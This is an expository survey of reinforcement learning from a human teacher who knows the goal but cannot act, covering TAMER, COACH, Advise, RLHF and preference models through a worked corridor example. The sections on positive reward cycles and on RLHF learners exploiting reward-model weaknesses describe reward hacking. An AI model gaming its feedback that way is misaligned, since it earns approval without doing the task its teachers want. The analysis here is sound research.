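# Learning from a Human Teacher Who Knows the Goal but Cannot Act

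## Who knows the goal, who acts, and what passes between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number that a programmer usually defines before training starts. For many tasks, nobody knows how to define that number, but a person watching the system can tell well enough whether it does what she wants. Researchers have therefore brought people into training as teachers. In one version of this arrangement, the teacher knows the goal but cannot act in the task's environment, while the learner can act there but does not know the goal at first. The teacher can guide the learner only through signals, such as button presses, words, ratings, or brain responses that an electrode picks up.

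Three questions identify the arrangement: who knows the goal, who can act, and which signals pass between the two. Answering them requires distinguishing acting from signalling. In *Framing the Problem of Interactive Task Learning*, Mitchell, Garrod and colleagues do this by separating the task environment from the communication channel. The task environment consists of the objects that somebody uses or creates while performing a task. The communication channel consists of whatever refers to those objects, such as a word or a pointing finger. A teacher who moves a fork to the left of the plate acts in the task environment, while one who tells the learner to put it there uses the channel. Because the distinction depends on how something is used, a robot's fingers belong to the channel when they point at a machine and to the task environment when they repair it.

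*Interaction for Task Instruction and Learning* (Thomaz, Lieven and colleagues) starts from a model in which teacher and learner can both change the world they share, then separates each party's communicative actions from its instrumental ones. Removing the teacher's instrumental actions leaves the division of labour described above. *Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft* (Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier, 2019) uses this division in a video-game task where one player, the Architect, sees a target structure and has to instruct another player, the Builder. *Learning to Guide and to Be Guided in the Architect-Builder Problem* (Barde, Karch and colleagues, 2021) studies a harder, related problem in which the messages have no agreed meaning at the outset.

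### Reinforcement learning in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It can step left or right, and a step against an end wall leaves it where it was. The target is cell 4, and an episode ends when the robot arrives there. The teacher knows the target and watches the robot, but she can only press buttons. The robot does not know which cell is the target.

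The state $s_t \in \{1,2,3,4,5\}$ is the robot's cell at time $t$, and the action $a_t \in \{\text{left}, \text{right}\}$ is the step it takes. The reward $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$ is 1 for a step that reaches cell 4 and 0 for any other. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot would receive this reward after every step. In the corridor, the reward represents the teacher's knowledge of the goal, and the robot never sees it. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$.

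The robot's total reward is $G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward two steps later counts for 0.81 times as much. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G \mid s_0 = s]$, is the robot's expected total if it starts there and follows its policy $\pi$. A robot that always steps right has a value of 1 in cell 3, 0.9 in cell 2 and 0.81 in cell 1. Its value in cell 5 is 0 because it pushes against the wall forever.

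The advantage compares one action with the policy's average behaviour in the same state. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define it as $A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected total after taking action $a$ once and following the policy from then on. For a robot that flips a coin in every cell, the value of cell 3 is about 0.74 and a step to the right is worth 1, so the advantage of that step is about 0.26. Once the robot has learned always to step right, the value of cell 3 is also 1 and the advantage of the same step is 0. The reward for the step is the same in both cases, so it matters whether a teacher's "good" is taken to mean reward or advantage.

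### Three senses of "cannot act"

Some teachers know how to do a task but have no means of doing it. A person who uses a brain-computer interface, a device that turns brain activity into signals for a machine, may know exactly how to move a cup but be unable to lift an arm. In the problem Barde and colleagues study, the teacher, called the architect, knows how every action changes the environment and would quickly solve the task if it could move the blocks itself.

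Control by proxy blurs the division between knowing the goal and acting on it. If a person sends "left" or "right" before every step and the robot always obeys, she acts through the robot much as a driver acts through a car, and the robot has to learn very little. The division is real only to the extent that the robot has something left to work out, such as what a signal means or what to do when no signal comes.

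Other teachers cannot act because they lack the skill. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train systems on tasks where people can recognise the behaviour they want but cannot demonstrate it, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. A manager who can try out a program but could not have written it is in the same position, as is the sports coach to whom Zhang and colleagues compare the human trainer. According to *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a person who gives evaluative advice need not know the solution, provided that she can assess the result of an action. Zhang and colleagues report that Warnell and others used human feedback to train agents on an Atari bowling game, and that the resulting policies outperformed the trainers. They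 add that performance could still depend on how good the trainer is at giving feedback, so a teacher's inability to do the task is harmless only if she can judge it well.

Some teachers can act, but badly. Someone with a joystick, for example, might drive a robot arm to a shelf jerkily and by a detour. This is common enough in robotics that *OHP-RL* (2026) criticises earlier methods that treat human interventions as possibly suboptimal but still imitate them in part. A learner that copies the teacher's movements copies the detour too, but if it uses them to infer where she was heading, it can reach the shelf without the detour. Lack of skill is therefore a matter of degree, and a teacher with a little skill belongs partly in the setting where the teacher cannot act. How far she belongs there depends on whether the learner imitates her actions or uses them as evidence of her goal.

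The remaining sense in which a teacher cannot act is lack of time. Christiano and colleagues argue that using a person's feedback directly as the reward would be prohibitively expensive when training requires hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In their experiments, contractors answered a query in 3 to 5 seconds on average and worked between 30 minutes and 5 hours in all. Acting alongside the robot takes far more of a person's time. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, describe a "human bottleneck" in methods where a supervisor stands ready to intervene, because constant vigilance brings fatigue, delay and expense that limit how long training can run.

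This sense of "cannot" is a weak one. An engineer who could write a program in an hour and check one in a minute has the means and the skill to write programs, but not the time to write a thousand. She probably has time to write one. A teacher who is short of time may therefore start with a demonstration and only judge after that, whereas a teacher who lacks the means cannot give the demonstration.

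### What a person in the loop can contribute

In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person's input during training shapes what the learner does or learns. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) lists preferences, demonstrations and corrective actions as the usual inputs. In robotics the term now often has a narrower meaning: an operator guides the robot while it practises and takes the controls when it gets into trouble. *BEE* (2026) compares the main methods by when the human takes over and what happens to the data afterwards. In HG-DAgger, the operator decides when to take over. HIL-SERL adds takeovers in states where the robot tends to fail and, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), stores the operator's corrections both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience.

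Such operators can clearly act. The older DAgger method is a less clear case, because it asks a human which action would have been right in states the learner has already visited. In the corridor, a teacher who cannot act could still answer "left" or "right". But for an arm with seven joints, hardly anyone could describe the right action in words or numbers, so the operator would have to move the arm to show it.

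Najar and Chetouani's survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) defines advice as teaching signals that a teacher can communicate "without executing the task" (quoted in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Advice about a particular situation may be guidance, which includes naming a single action to perform, or feedback on what the learner did. Feedback may be evaluative or corrective. Corrective feedback implies that the action was wrong and supplies a better one, either as an instruction or as a demonstration. Of these two, a teacher who cannot act can give only the instruction.

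These inputs look too different to compare, but Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of them as a choice. The teacher picks an option $c$ from a set $C$, and a grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into a trajectory, that is, a course of behaviour for the robot. If $r$ is the reward function she has in mind, the probability of her choice is

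$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c)))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta \, r(\psi(c')))}$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and at very large $\beta$ she always picks the best. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from her choice, raising its belief in reward functions under which that choice would have been likely. For a comparison, $C$ holds the two clips on the screen. For a demonstration, $C$ holds every trajectory she might have shown. Nobody writes this set out, and according to the paper, a wrong guess about it can spoil the inference.

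The table lists the main forms. Its third column follows Jeon and colleagues, who cover a human supplying an improved trajectory, which is similar to takeover, but do not treat takeover separately.

| Form | What the teacher does | What the learner can conclude | If she has no means | If she has no skill | If she has no time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Performs the task | This course beats all others she could have shown | Lost | A rough clue at best | One or a few |
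| Takeover | Seizes the controls, then returns them | Her course beats the one the learner was on | Lost | A rough clue at best | Lost, since someone must keep watch |
| Physical correction | Pushes the robot off its path | The new path beats those that other pushes would have produced | Lost | Partly survives, as a nudge takes less skill | Lost in long training |
| Rating | Scores what the learner did | The course was better or worse than she expected | Survives | Survives if she can judge | Survives on a sample |
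| Comparison | Picks the better of two courses | The chosen course beats the other | Survives | Survives if she can judge | Survives on a sample |
| Instruction | Says beforehand what to do | Courses that fit her words beat those that fit other words | Survives | Survives where she knows the right step | Survives if broad, not step by step |
| Description | Says what happened or what a good result looks like | Which courses fit the words, and so which fit the goal | Survives | Survives | Survives on a sample |

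An off switch is a borderline case between acting and communicating. Pressing it changes what happens in the world, but the person who presses it cannot achieve the goal herself. Jeon and colleagues interpret the press as a comparison, in which she prefers the robot's course up to that moment, followed by standing still, to the course it was about to complete. Under this interpretation, the robot learns from the press as well as stopping.

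### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most widely used case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chat assistants on people's judgements of their answers. In the version by Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at the same time. The learner acts, and a standard algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward; a person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better of the two; and a neural network, the reward model, learns to predict her choices. The model assumes that the probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is $e^{R_1}/(e^{R_1}+e^{R_2})$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards it predicts for the two clips. If one clip's total is one unit higher, it has a 73% chance of being preferred. Because the model supplies a reward for every step, the person has to judge less than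 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of her time was enough for the backflip. However, the learner is trained on the model's estimate of her preferences, and Christiano and colleagues found that they had to keep collecting comparisons during training to stop it exploiting the model's weaknesses.

### Neighbouring problems

Imitation learning also works without a reward function, but it starts from records of what an expert did in each state, and a teacher who cannot act produces no such records. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, fits a policy to the expert's recorded actions as one would fit any classifier.

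Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. It assumes that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that this assumption rules out most teaching. For example, making coffee as efficiently as possible while a robot passively watches is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. They propose a game in which a human and a robot have the same reward function, but only the human knows it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) treats learning from demonstrations as a special case of this game, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) keeps the assumption that only the human knows the reward function.

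In the game, both players act, and the next state follows the distribution $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$, where $a^H$ is the human's action and $a^R$ is the robot's. If $a^H$ makes no difference to $s'$, the human's actions can only inform the robot, and she is a teacher who cannot act. Christiano and colleagues describe their own method as an instance of the game in which the human may only state preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also distinguish their game from the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer designs incentives for employees with desires of their own. The robot in their game has no competing interests, so any failure comes from a lack of information.

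In ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, every agent receives a reward and can learn from it even if the others tell it nothing, whereas Barde and colleagues give their builder no reward. Feudal learning, a type of hierarchical system, is closer to their setup. A manager sets a worker's reward so as to raise its own return, and the worker learns from that reward. But the manager intervenes directly in the worker's learning process, which Barde and colleagues consider unfeasible between physically separate agents. A teacher outside the machine can change only what the learner observes, so a button press becomes a reward only if an engineer has designed the learner to treat it as one.

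### One press, several lessons

Suppose the robot in the corridor steps from cell 2 to cell 3, the teacher presses a button, and the robot's designer knows that the button expresses approval. The designer could still interpret the press in several ways. It could be a reward of 1, which the robot should collect as often as possible. It could mean that "right" is the correct action in cell 2, or that moving right was better than what the robot usually does there (a positive advantage). It might be evidence that the target is somewhere to the right of cell 2, or a sign that the robot has reached it. A teacher who thinks ahead may even intend it as an instruction to keep moving right.

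These readings lead to different behaviour. A teacher whose approval tracks advantage will stop pressing once the robot always steps right, so a robot that treats presses as reward will stop receiving it just when it has learned the step. Two well-known methods, TAMER and COACH, make different assumptions about which quantity a person's feedback expresses. Zhang and colleagues report tests with simulated feedback in which convergence depended critically on whether the feedback matched the method's assumption. Outside the laboratory, feedback can express an even wider range of things. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that a person's feedback to an assistant may concern one action, a mistaken guess about her goal, a general preference or the limits of the help she wants, and they warn against treating these as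 interchangeable.

Woodward and Wood (2012), in *Learning from Humans as an I-POMDP*, propose treating every signal from the teacher as an observation that gives evidence about something hidden, and never adding it to a total of rewards. They leave open whether some signals belong in the learner's objective. Their proposal makes it possible to calculate how much a signal changes the robot's beliefs about the target. Suppose the teacher has a blue button and a yellow button. After every step she presses one if the robot has moved towards the target and the other if it has moved away, and she presses the wrong button one time in ten. At the start, each of the five cells is equally likely to be the target. The robot steps from cell 2 to cell 3, and she presses blue. If the robot knows that blue means "towards", cells 3, 4 and 5 rise to 31% each and cells 1 and 2 fall to about 3% each. If it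 knows that blue means "away", cells 1 and 2 rise to 43% each and the other three fall to about 5% each. If it considers both meanings equally likely, all five cells stay at 20%.

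## Evaluative feedback as reward, as a label and as advantage

Most algorithms for evaluative feedback assume that the learner already knows which signal means "good" and which means "bad". They differ in which reinforcement learning quantity they equate with the teacher's feedback, and therefore in how they change the policy.

### Reward to accumulate

The simplest approach puts the teacher's signal where the reward would go and leaves the rest of reinforcement learning as it is. In Q-learning, a standard algorithm, the learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. When the action leads to state $s'$ and the teacher sends the number $f$, the learner revises its estimate:

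$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(f + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right)$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The last term is a prediction of all later feedback, so this learner will choose an action that brings criticism now if it expects enough praise later.

The approach has had some success. Zhang and colleagues describe a system by Pilarski and others in which the teacher sent +0.5 or −0.5 and silence counted as 0. It learned useful policies from consistent feedback and worse ones from inconsistent feedback. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, add that this work was on controlling a prosthetic arm, and that another group trained a program in an online chat room on feedback from its users. That group ran into difficulty as the feedback dwindled.

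The corridor shows a deeper problem. Suppose the teacher sends +1 for every step towards cell 4 and −0.5 for every step away, the discount factor is 0.9, and the episode ends at cell 4. From cell 3, the robot can finish at once and collect 1. It can also step back to cell 2, return to cell 3 and start again. If $v$ is the value of shuttling like this for ever, then

$$v = -0.5 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81\,v, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \frac{0.4}{0.19} \approx 2.1$$

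Shuttling is worth about twice as much as finishing, so a robot that maximises total reward never finishes. This kind of loop is called a positive reward cycle. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, earlier research found that learners often get stuck in these cycles when they treat human feedback as reward.

In the corridor, the teacher could break the cycle by raising the penalty for a step away to more than 0.71. In a larger task, she would have to check every loop the learner might find. People also tend to give more praise than blame (see the review by Poole and Lee, 2021, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*), and this makes profitable loops more likely.

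Potential-based shaping adds hints to a reward without creating such loops. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates the classical result. The designer gives each state $s$ a fixed potential $\Phi(s)$ and adds a hint of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Successive hints cancel along any path. If cell 4 has potential 0, every path from cell 3 earns $-\Phi(3)$ in hints, whether the robot finishes or shuttles for ever, so the hints cannot change which policy is best. But this guarantee covers only hints that supplement a task reward. If such hints from the teacher were the robot's only reward, finishing would earn no more than shuttling for ever.

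Poole and Lee review another remedy, from Knox and Stone, who trained learners on a model of human feedback and varied the discount factor. The learners were tested in a grid world and in mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. Learners that looked further ahead coped better when the grid's layout changed, but they also began to exploit the praise. Knox and Stone fixed this by letting the task continue after the learner reached the goal. In the corridor, this would mean returning the robot to cell 1 after each arrival and continuing the count. The direct route then earns +1 at every step, for a total of 10, while shuttling still earns 2.1.

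### TAMER: predicted approval, one step ahead

Knox and Stone's best-known method avoids the cycle by not adding feedback up at all. In TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), the learner predicts how much approval each available action would get from the teacher and takes the action with the highest prediction. If $\hat h_w(s,a)$ is the prediction, with adjustable weights $w$, and the teacher sends $H$, the learner updates the weights as in ordinary regression:

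$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\left(H - \hat h_w(s,a)\right)\nabla_w \hat h_w(s,a), \qquad \pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat h_w(s,a)$$

The gradient $\nabla_w \hat h_w$ gives the effect of each weight on the prediction, so the update moves the prediction towards the teacher's feedback. In cell 3 the robot learns to predict +1 for a step right and −0.5 for a step left, and it steps right without counting the praise it could earn later by coming back.

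The drawback is that the teacher's feedback on a step must reflect where the step leads, because the learner will not look ahead. According to Zhang and colleagues, TAMER treats the feedback as roughly $Q^{\pi_H}(s,a)$, the value of the action if the learner afterwards followed the policy $\pi_H$ that the teacher has in mind. This value depends only on her target policy, so she should praise a good step as much the hundredth time as the first.

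A teacher also needs time to react. MacGlashan and colleagues give a typical delay of 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, during which a robot that decides every 33 milliseconds has made between 6 and 24 further decisions. Finding the decision that a press refers to is a form of the credit assignment problem. TAMER handles it with a probability distribution over delays. If a step lasted from time $t_1$ to $t_2$ and the teacher pressed at time $t_h$, the step receives the credit

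$$c = \int_{t_h - t_2}^{t_h - t_1} f_{\text{delay}}(x)\,dx$$

where $f_{\text{delay}}$ is the density of reaction times. Suppose each corridor step takes 0.3 seconds, all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds are equally likely, and the teacher presses one second after the robot starts. The step from 0 to 0.3 seconds gets 17% of the credit, the next one 50%, and the one after that 33%. The step in progress when she presses gets none, because she cannot yet have reacted to it.

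Knox and Stone used these shares in two ways. In one, the learner compares the press with the sum of its predictions for the candidate steps, weighted by their shares. In the other, it adds up each step's shares of all presses and treats the total as the teacher's rating of that step. Deep TAMER, which Warnell and colleagues used to learn Atari bowling, trains a neural network on screen images. It pairs every recent step with the full press and weights each training example by the step's share of the credit. Poole and Lee report good performance when credit is distributed uniformly over delays from 0.28 to 4 seconds, and much worse performance with a gamma distribution, which concentrates the credit on short delays.

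In early tests in simple two-dimensional environments, TAMER learned faster than SARSA(λ), a conventional algorithm that learns from a programmed reward, but SARSA(λ) eventually reached better policies. Knox and Stone then tried to combine the teacher's approval with the programmed reward. They compared using the predicted approval in the learner's reward, in its value estimates, or only when choosing an action. The last option kept most of TAMER's early speed. These tests covered only mountain car and cart-pole, in which the learner balances a pole on a cart, but they suggest that a teacher's approval works better as advice about actions than as extra reward.

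### A noisy label on the action

Griffith and colleagues took this idea further in 2013. In their method, called Advise or policy shaping, "good" and "bad" are labels that state whether an action was the right one, and the teacher sometimes gets the label wrong. Let $C$ be the probability that a label is correct and $d$ the number of positive labels minus the number of negative ones for an action in a state. Zhang and colleagues give the resulting probability that the action is right as

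$$P_c(a) = \frac{C^{d}}{C^{d} + (1-C)^{d}}$$

The formula is Bayes' rule with a prior probability of 0.5 that the action is right. With $C = 0.8$, one positive label raises that probability to 0.8, and two raise it to $0.64/(0.64+0.04) \approx 0.94$. One positive and one negative label cancel, leaving it at 0.5. At $C = 0.5$ the teacher is guessing, so the probability stays at 0.5 however many labels arrive.

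A learner with its own preferences multiplies them by this probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the robot in cell 3 has chosen right with probability 0.3 and left with probability 0.7. The teacher has approved "right" twice and condemned "left" once, so "right" has about a 0.94 chance of being correct and "left" has a 0.2 chance. The products are 0.28 and 0.14, so the robot now steps right about two times in three. The robot doesn't add feedback to a running total of reward, so there is no positive reward cycle.

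Researchers disagree about how to classify the method. Zhang and colleagues classify it as using feedback as reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) and *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describe the feedback as a label of whether the action is optimal. The formula supports the second description, because a label changes only the probability of the action it concerns.

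The weak point is $C$. If the designer fixes it at 0.8, ten positive and eight negative labels count as much as two positive ones, although such an even split suggests a teacher who is close to guessing. The formula also does not account for silence. Zhang and colleagues cite Loftin and others, who found that some teachers praise correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others punish mistakes and ignore correct actions. Suppose a teacher praises 90% of correct steps and never responds to a wrong one. If correct and wrong steps are equally likely beforehand, a step she doesn't respond to has a 9% chance of being correct. Loftin and colleagues therefore built SABL, which estimates how often a given teacher responds to each kind of action. When Cederborg and others told teachers that the learner would take silence as approval, or as disapproval, the meaning of the teachers' silence changed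 accordingly.

### COACH: better than usual

TAMER and Advise both assume that the feedback an action should get in a given state doesn't depend on how the learner currently behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this is false, since a teacher may praise a clumsy attempt by a beginner and criticise the same attempt by an expert. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the learner currently does on average.

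In a task with a single move, worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, a learner that makes the right move with probability $p$ earns $p$ on average. The right move therefore has an advantage of $1-p$ and the wrong one $-p$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.95, praise for the right move should fall from 0.5 to 0.05, while blame for the wrong one should grow from 0.5 to 0.95. The feedback always averages zero over the learner's own choices, so the learner cannot expect to collect more praise than blame.

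COACH applies the feedback directly to the policy. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The gradient points in the direction that makes action $a$ more likely. Praise moves the parameters in that direction, and blame moves them in the opposite direction. This is the standard policy-gradient update, except that the teacher's signal replaces the advantage, which a program would normally have to estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the teacher sends the true advantage, the method converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. To send it exactly, she would have to see the learner's policy, but in practice she has to estimate that policy from what the learner does.

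Advantage feedback reproduces three strategies known from animal training. The teacher gives less praise as a behaviour becomes routine, and larger signals for larger improvements. She may also reward a mediocre action at first and punish it once the learner has improved. MacGlashan and colleagues call this third strategy policy shaping, but it is unrelated to Griffith's method of the same name. For example, suppose three actions lead to total rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. The middle action has an advantage of about +0.6 while the learner nearly always takes the worst action, and about −0.4 once it nearly always takes the best.

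### Do people give feedback this way?

MacGlashan and colleagues tested their claim with online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They could rate each step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The researchers told them beforehand that the dog was "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed them examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

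Each dog's behaviour was in fact fixed in advance. It matched the dog's description for two episodes, and in the third every dog took the alright route. The researchers then compared verdicts on the first step of the third episode, which was the same in every group.

| How the dog had behaved before | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
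| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The same step earned approval after bad behaviour and disapproval otherwise, and the bad group differed significantly from each of the others. This is strong evidence against the assumption that feedback ignores the learner's current policy, but weaker evidence that feedback equals advantage. When a dog in the alright group repeats its usual step, it matches its own average, so the advantage is zero, yet participants gave that step clearly negative marks. They may have been comparing the dog with the route they wanted, or losing patience with a dog that had ignored them for two episodes.

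The robot tests used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers trained it with a game controller that sent +1, +4 or −1. The five target behaviours included following a ball, backing away from it when it was near, and travelling back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. With COACH, the robot learned each of the five in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned the three simple ones but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts.

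TAMER once lost behaviour it had already learned. The trainer first taught the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, using many rapid rewards that added up to a large total. The trainer then taught it to move forward when it saw only the cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded this once, it moved forward. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had predicted for staying still, so TAMER lowered that prediction. Under COACH, any praise makes the praised action more likely.

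The second failure has less to do with what feedback means. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lure it to the cylinder, and then gave +4 for the whole approach. COACH can reward a whole sequence because it keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent decisions:

$$e \leftarrow \lambda e + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-d} \mid s_{t-d}), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha f e$$

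The offset $d$ allows for the teacher's reaction time, and the researchers set it to 6 decisions, or about 0.2 seconds. The decay rate $\lambda$ controls how far back a signal reaches. The +1 and −1 buttons used 0.95, which halves the credit about every half second. The +4 button used 0.9999, which halves it about every four minutes, longer than it took to train any of the behaviours. TAMER spread each signal over decisions 0.2 to 0.8 seconds old. It would probably have failed the lure test even if the trainer's feedback had matched its assumptions, so the test is weak evidence about whether people's feedback is closer to advantage.

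Deep COACH, by Arumugam and colleagues, extends the method to neural networks that learn from raw images. The network first learns to compress 10,000 images collected while acting at random, so the teacher's few signals only have to train its last layers. The learner stores short stretches of experience, each ending in a signal from the teacher, and reuses them in later updates. Another term in the update keeps the action probabilities fairly even, so a few signals visibly change what the learner does.

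Two of the researchers trained Deep COACH in the video game Minecraft to either walk to a gold block or patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than a hundred feedback signals to teach. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it stopped often while patrolling and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned. Deep COACH forgot too, but usually recovered after a few updates. The original COACH, which used a linear policy on the same compressed images, failed at both tasks. The trainers gave less feedback as Deep COACH improved, as the advantage reading predicts. However, they had designed the algorithm and knew what kind of feedback suited it, so the experiment does not show that an ordinary teacher would do the same.

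### When teacher and algorithm disagree

The readings differ even for a perfectly consistent teacher. The table shows the feedback she would send in the corridor under each reading, with a reward of 1 for reaching cell 4 and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Step | One-step reward | Value under the target policy | Label | Advantage while the robot flips a coin | Advantage once it always steps right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
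| 3 to 4 | 1 | 1 | Good | +0.26 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.9 | Good | +0.14 | 0 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 0.81 | Bad | −0.26 | −0.19 |

If feedback is read as a value, the step from cell 3 back to cell 2 gets 0.81, a high positive number, because the robot can still reach the target soon afterwards. TAMER can use that number because it compares it with the 1 it predicts for stepping right. But a person who presses "bad" for the same step is not reporting this value.

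Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, studied learning when the designer cannot know in advance which kind of feedback a teacher will choose. They considered one-step reward, advantage, and what they call policy feedback, which is 1 if the action matches the teacher's target policy and 0 otherwise. They argue that the original COACH should converge under advantage feedback but can settle on a poor policy under the other two, because it ignores the discount factor. For example, suppose one route gives a reward of 4 now and 10 a step later, while another gives 10 now and nothing afterwards. The first is better if the discount factor is above 0.6 and the second if it is below, but COACH always behaves as if the factor were 1.

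Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by $\gamma^t$, where $t$ is the number of steps since the episode began, and keeps a trace that does not decay within the episode. Each action therefore gets credit for all the feedback that follows it. If the feedback is one-step reward, those later signals add up to the action's long-term value, which is what a policy gradient needs. If it is advantage, the later signals average zero under the current policy, leaving only the feedback on the action itself, so the same update works for both. Shah and colleagues prove convergence under all three kinds of feedback, although the learner may converge to a local optimum or a saddle point.

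Their proof for policy feedback assumes that a correct policy earns 1 at every step forever, so each mistake can only lower the total. The corridor violates this assumption if the episode ends at cell 4, because the praise ends too. From cell 3, finishing earns 1, while shuttling earns 0 and 1 in turn, for a discounted total of $0.9/0.19 \approx 4.7$. A learner that adds up these labels has an even stronger reason to shuttle than under the +1 and −0.5 scheme. The result therefore holds for tasks that never end, or for teachers who keep approving after the learner reaches the goal.

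Shah and colleagues also ran E-COACH, Q-learning and TAMER with simulated feedback in a ten-by-ten grid. E-COACH and Q-learning did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did well with policy feedback but failed with one-step reward because, as the table shows, it would predict the same reward of 0 in cell 2 for stepping towards the target as for stepping away. TAMER also had difficulty with advantage feedback. This conflicts with earlier simulations in the conference version of *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, where, as Shah and colleagues point out, TAMER handled advantage feedback well.

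A TAMER learner that kept its predictions up to date would choose correctly, because the best action at any moment has the highest advantage. But its predictions for actions it seldom takes can become outdated. In the task with three actions, the middle one may have earned +0.6 while the learner was still poor. Once the learner routinely takes the best action, that action's advantage falls to 0, and the learner may return to the middle action because it still predicts +0.6 for it. Whether this happens depends on how quickly the predictions change and how often the learner tries other actions, so a difference in set-up could explain the conflicting results. Shah and colleagues leave open how TAMER responds to advantage feedback.

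### Comparisons: return or regret

In RLHF, the teacher says which of two clips is better. Liu and colleagues instead have a teacher score whole episodes from 0 to 10, and the learner converts the scores into comparisons, which count for more the further apart the scores are. Comparisons need interpreting too, so using them doesn't avoid the dispute. Christiano and colleagues model people as preferring the clip with the larger sum of rewards, known as its partial return.

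Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead compare regret, meaning how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best possible decisions. For a clip $\sigma$, regret is the sum of the optimal advantages with the sign reversed:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

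The asterisk means that the learner follows the best policy afterwards. The probability of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is then

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\text{regret}(\sigma_1) - \text{regret}(\sigma_2)}}$$

COACH measures an action against the learner's current policy. Regret is relative to the best policy, so it does not change as the learner improves.

Suppose each step in the corridor gives a reward of −1 until the robot reaches cell 4, with no discounting. In one clip the robot walks from cell 1 to cell 3, and in another it walks from cell 3 to cell 1. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip, which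 is surely closer to how people would actually choose.

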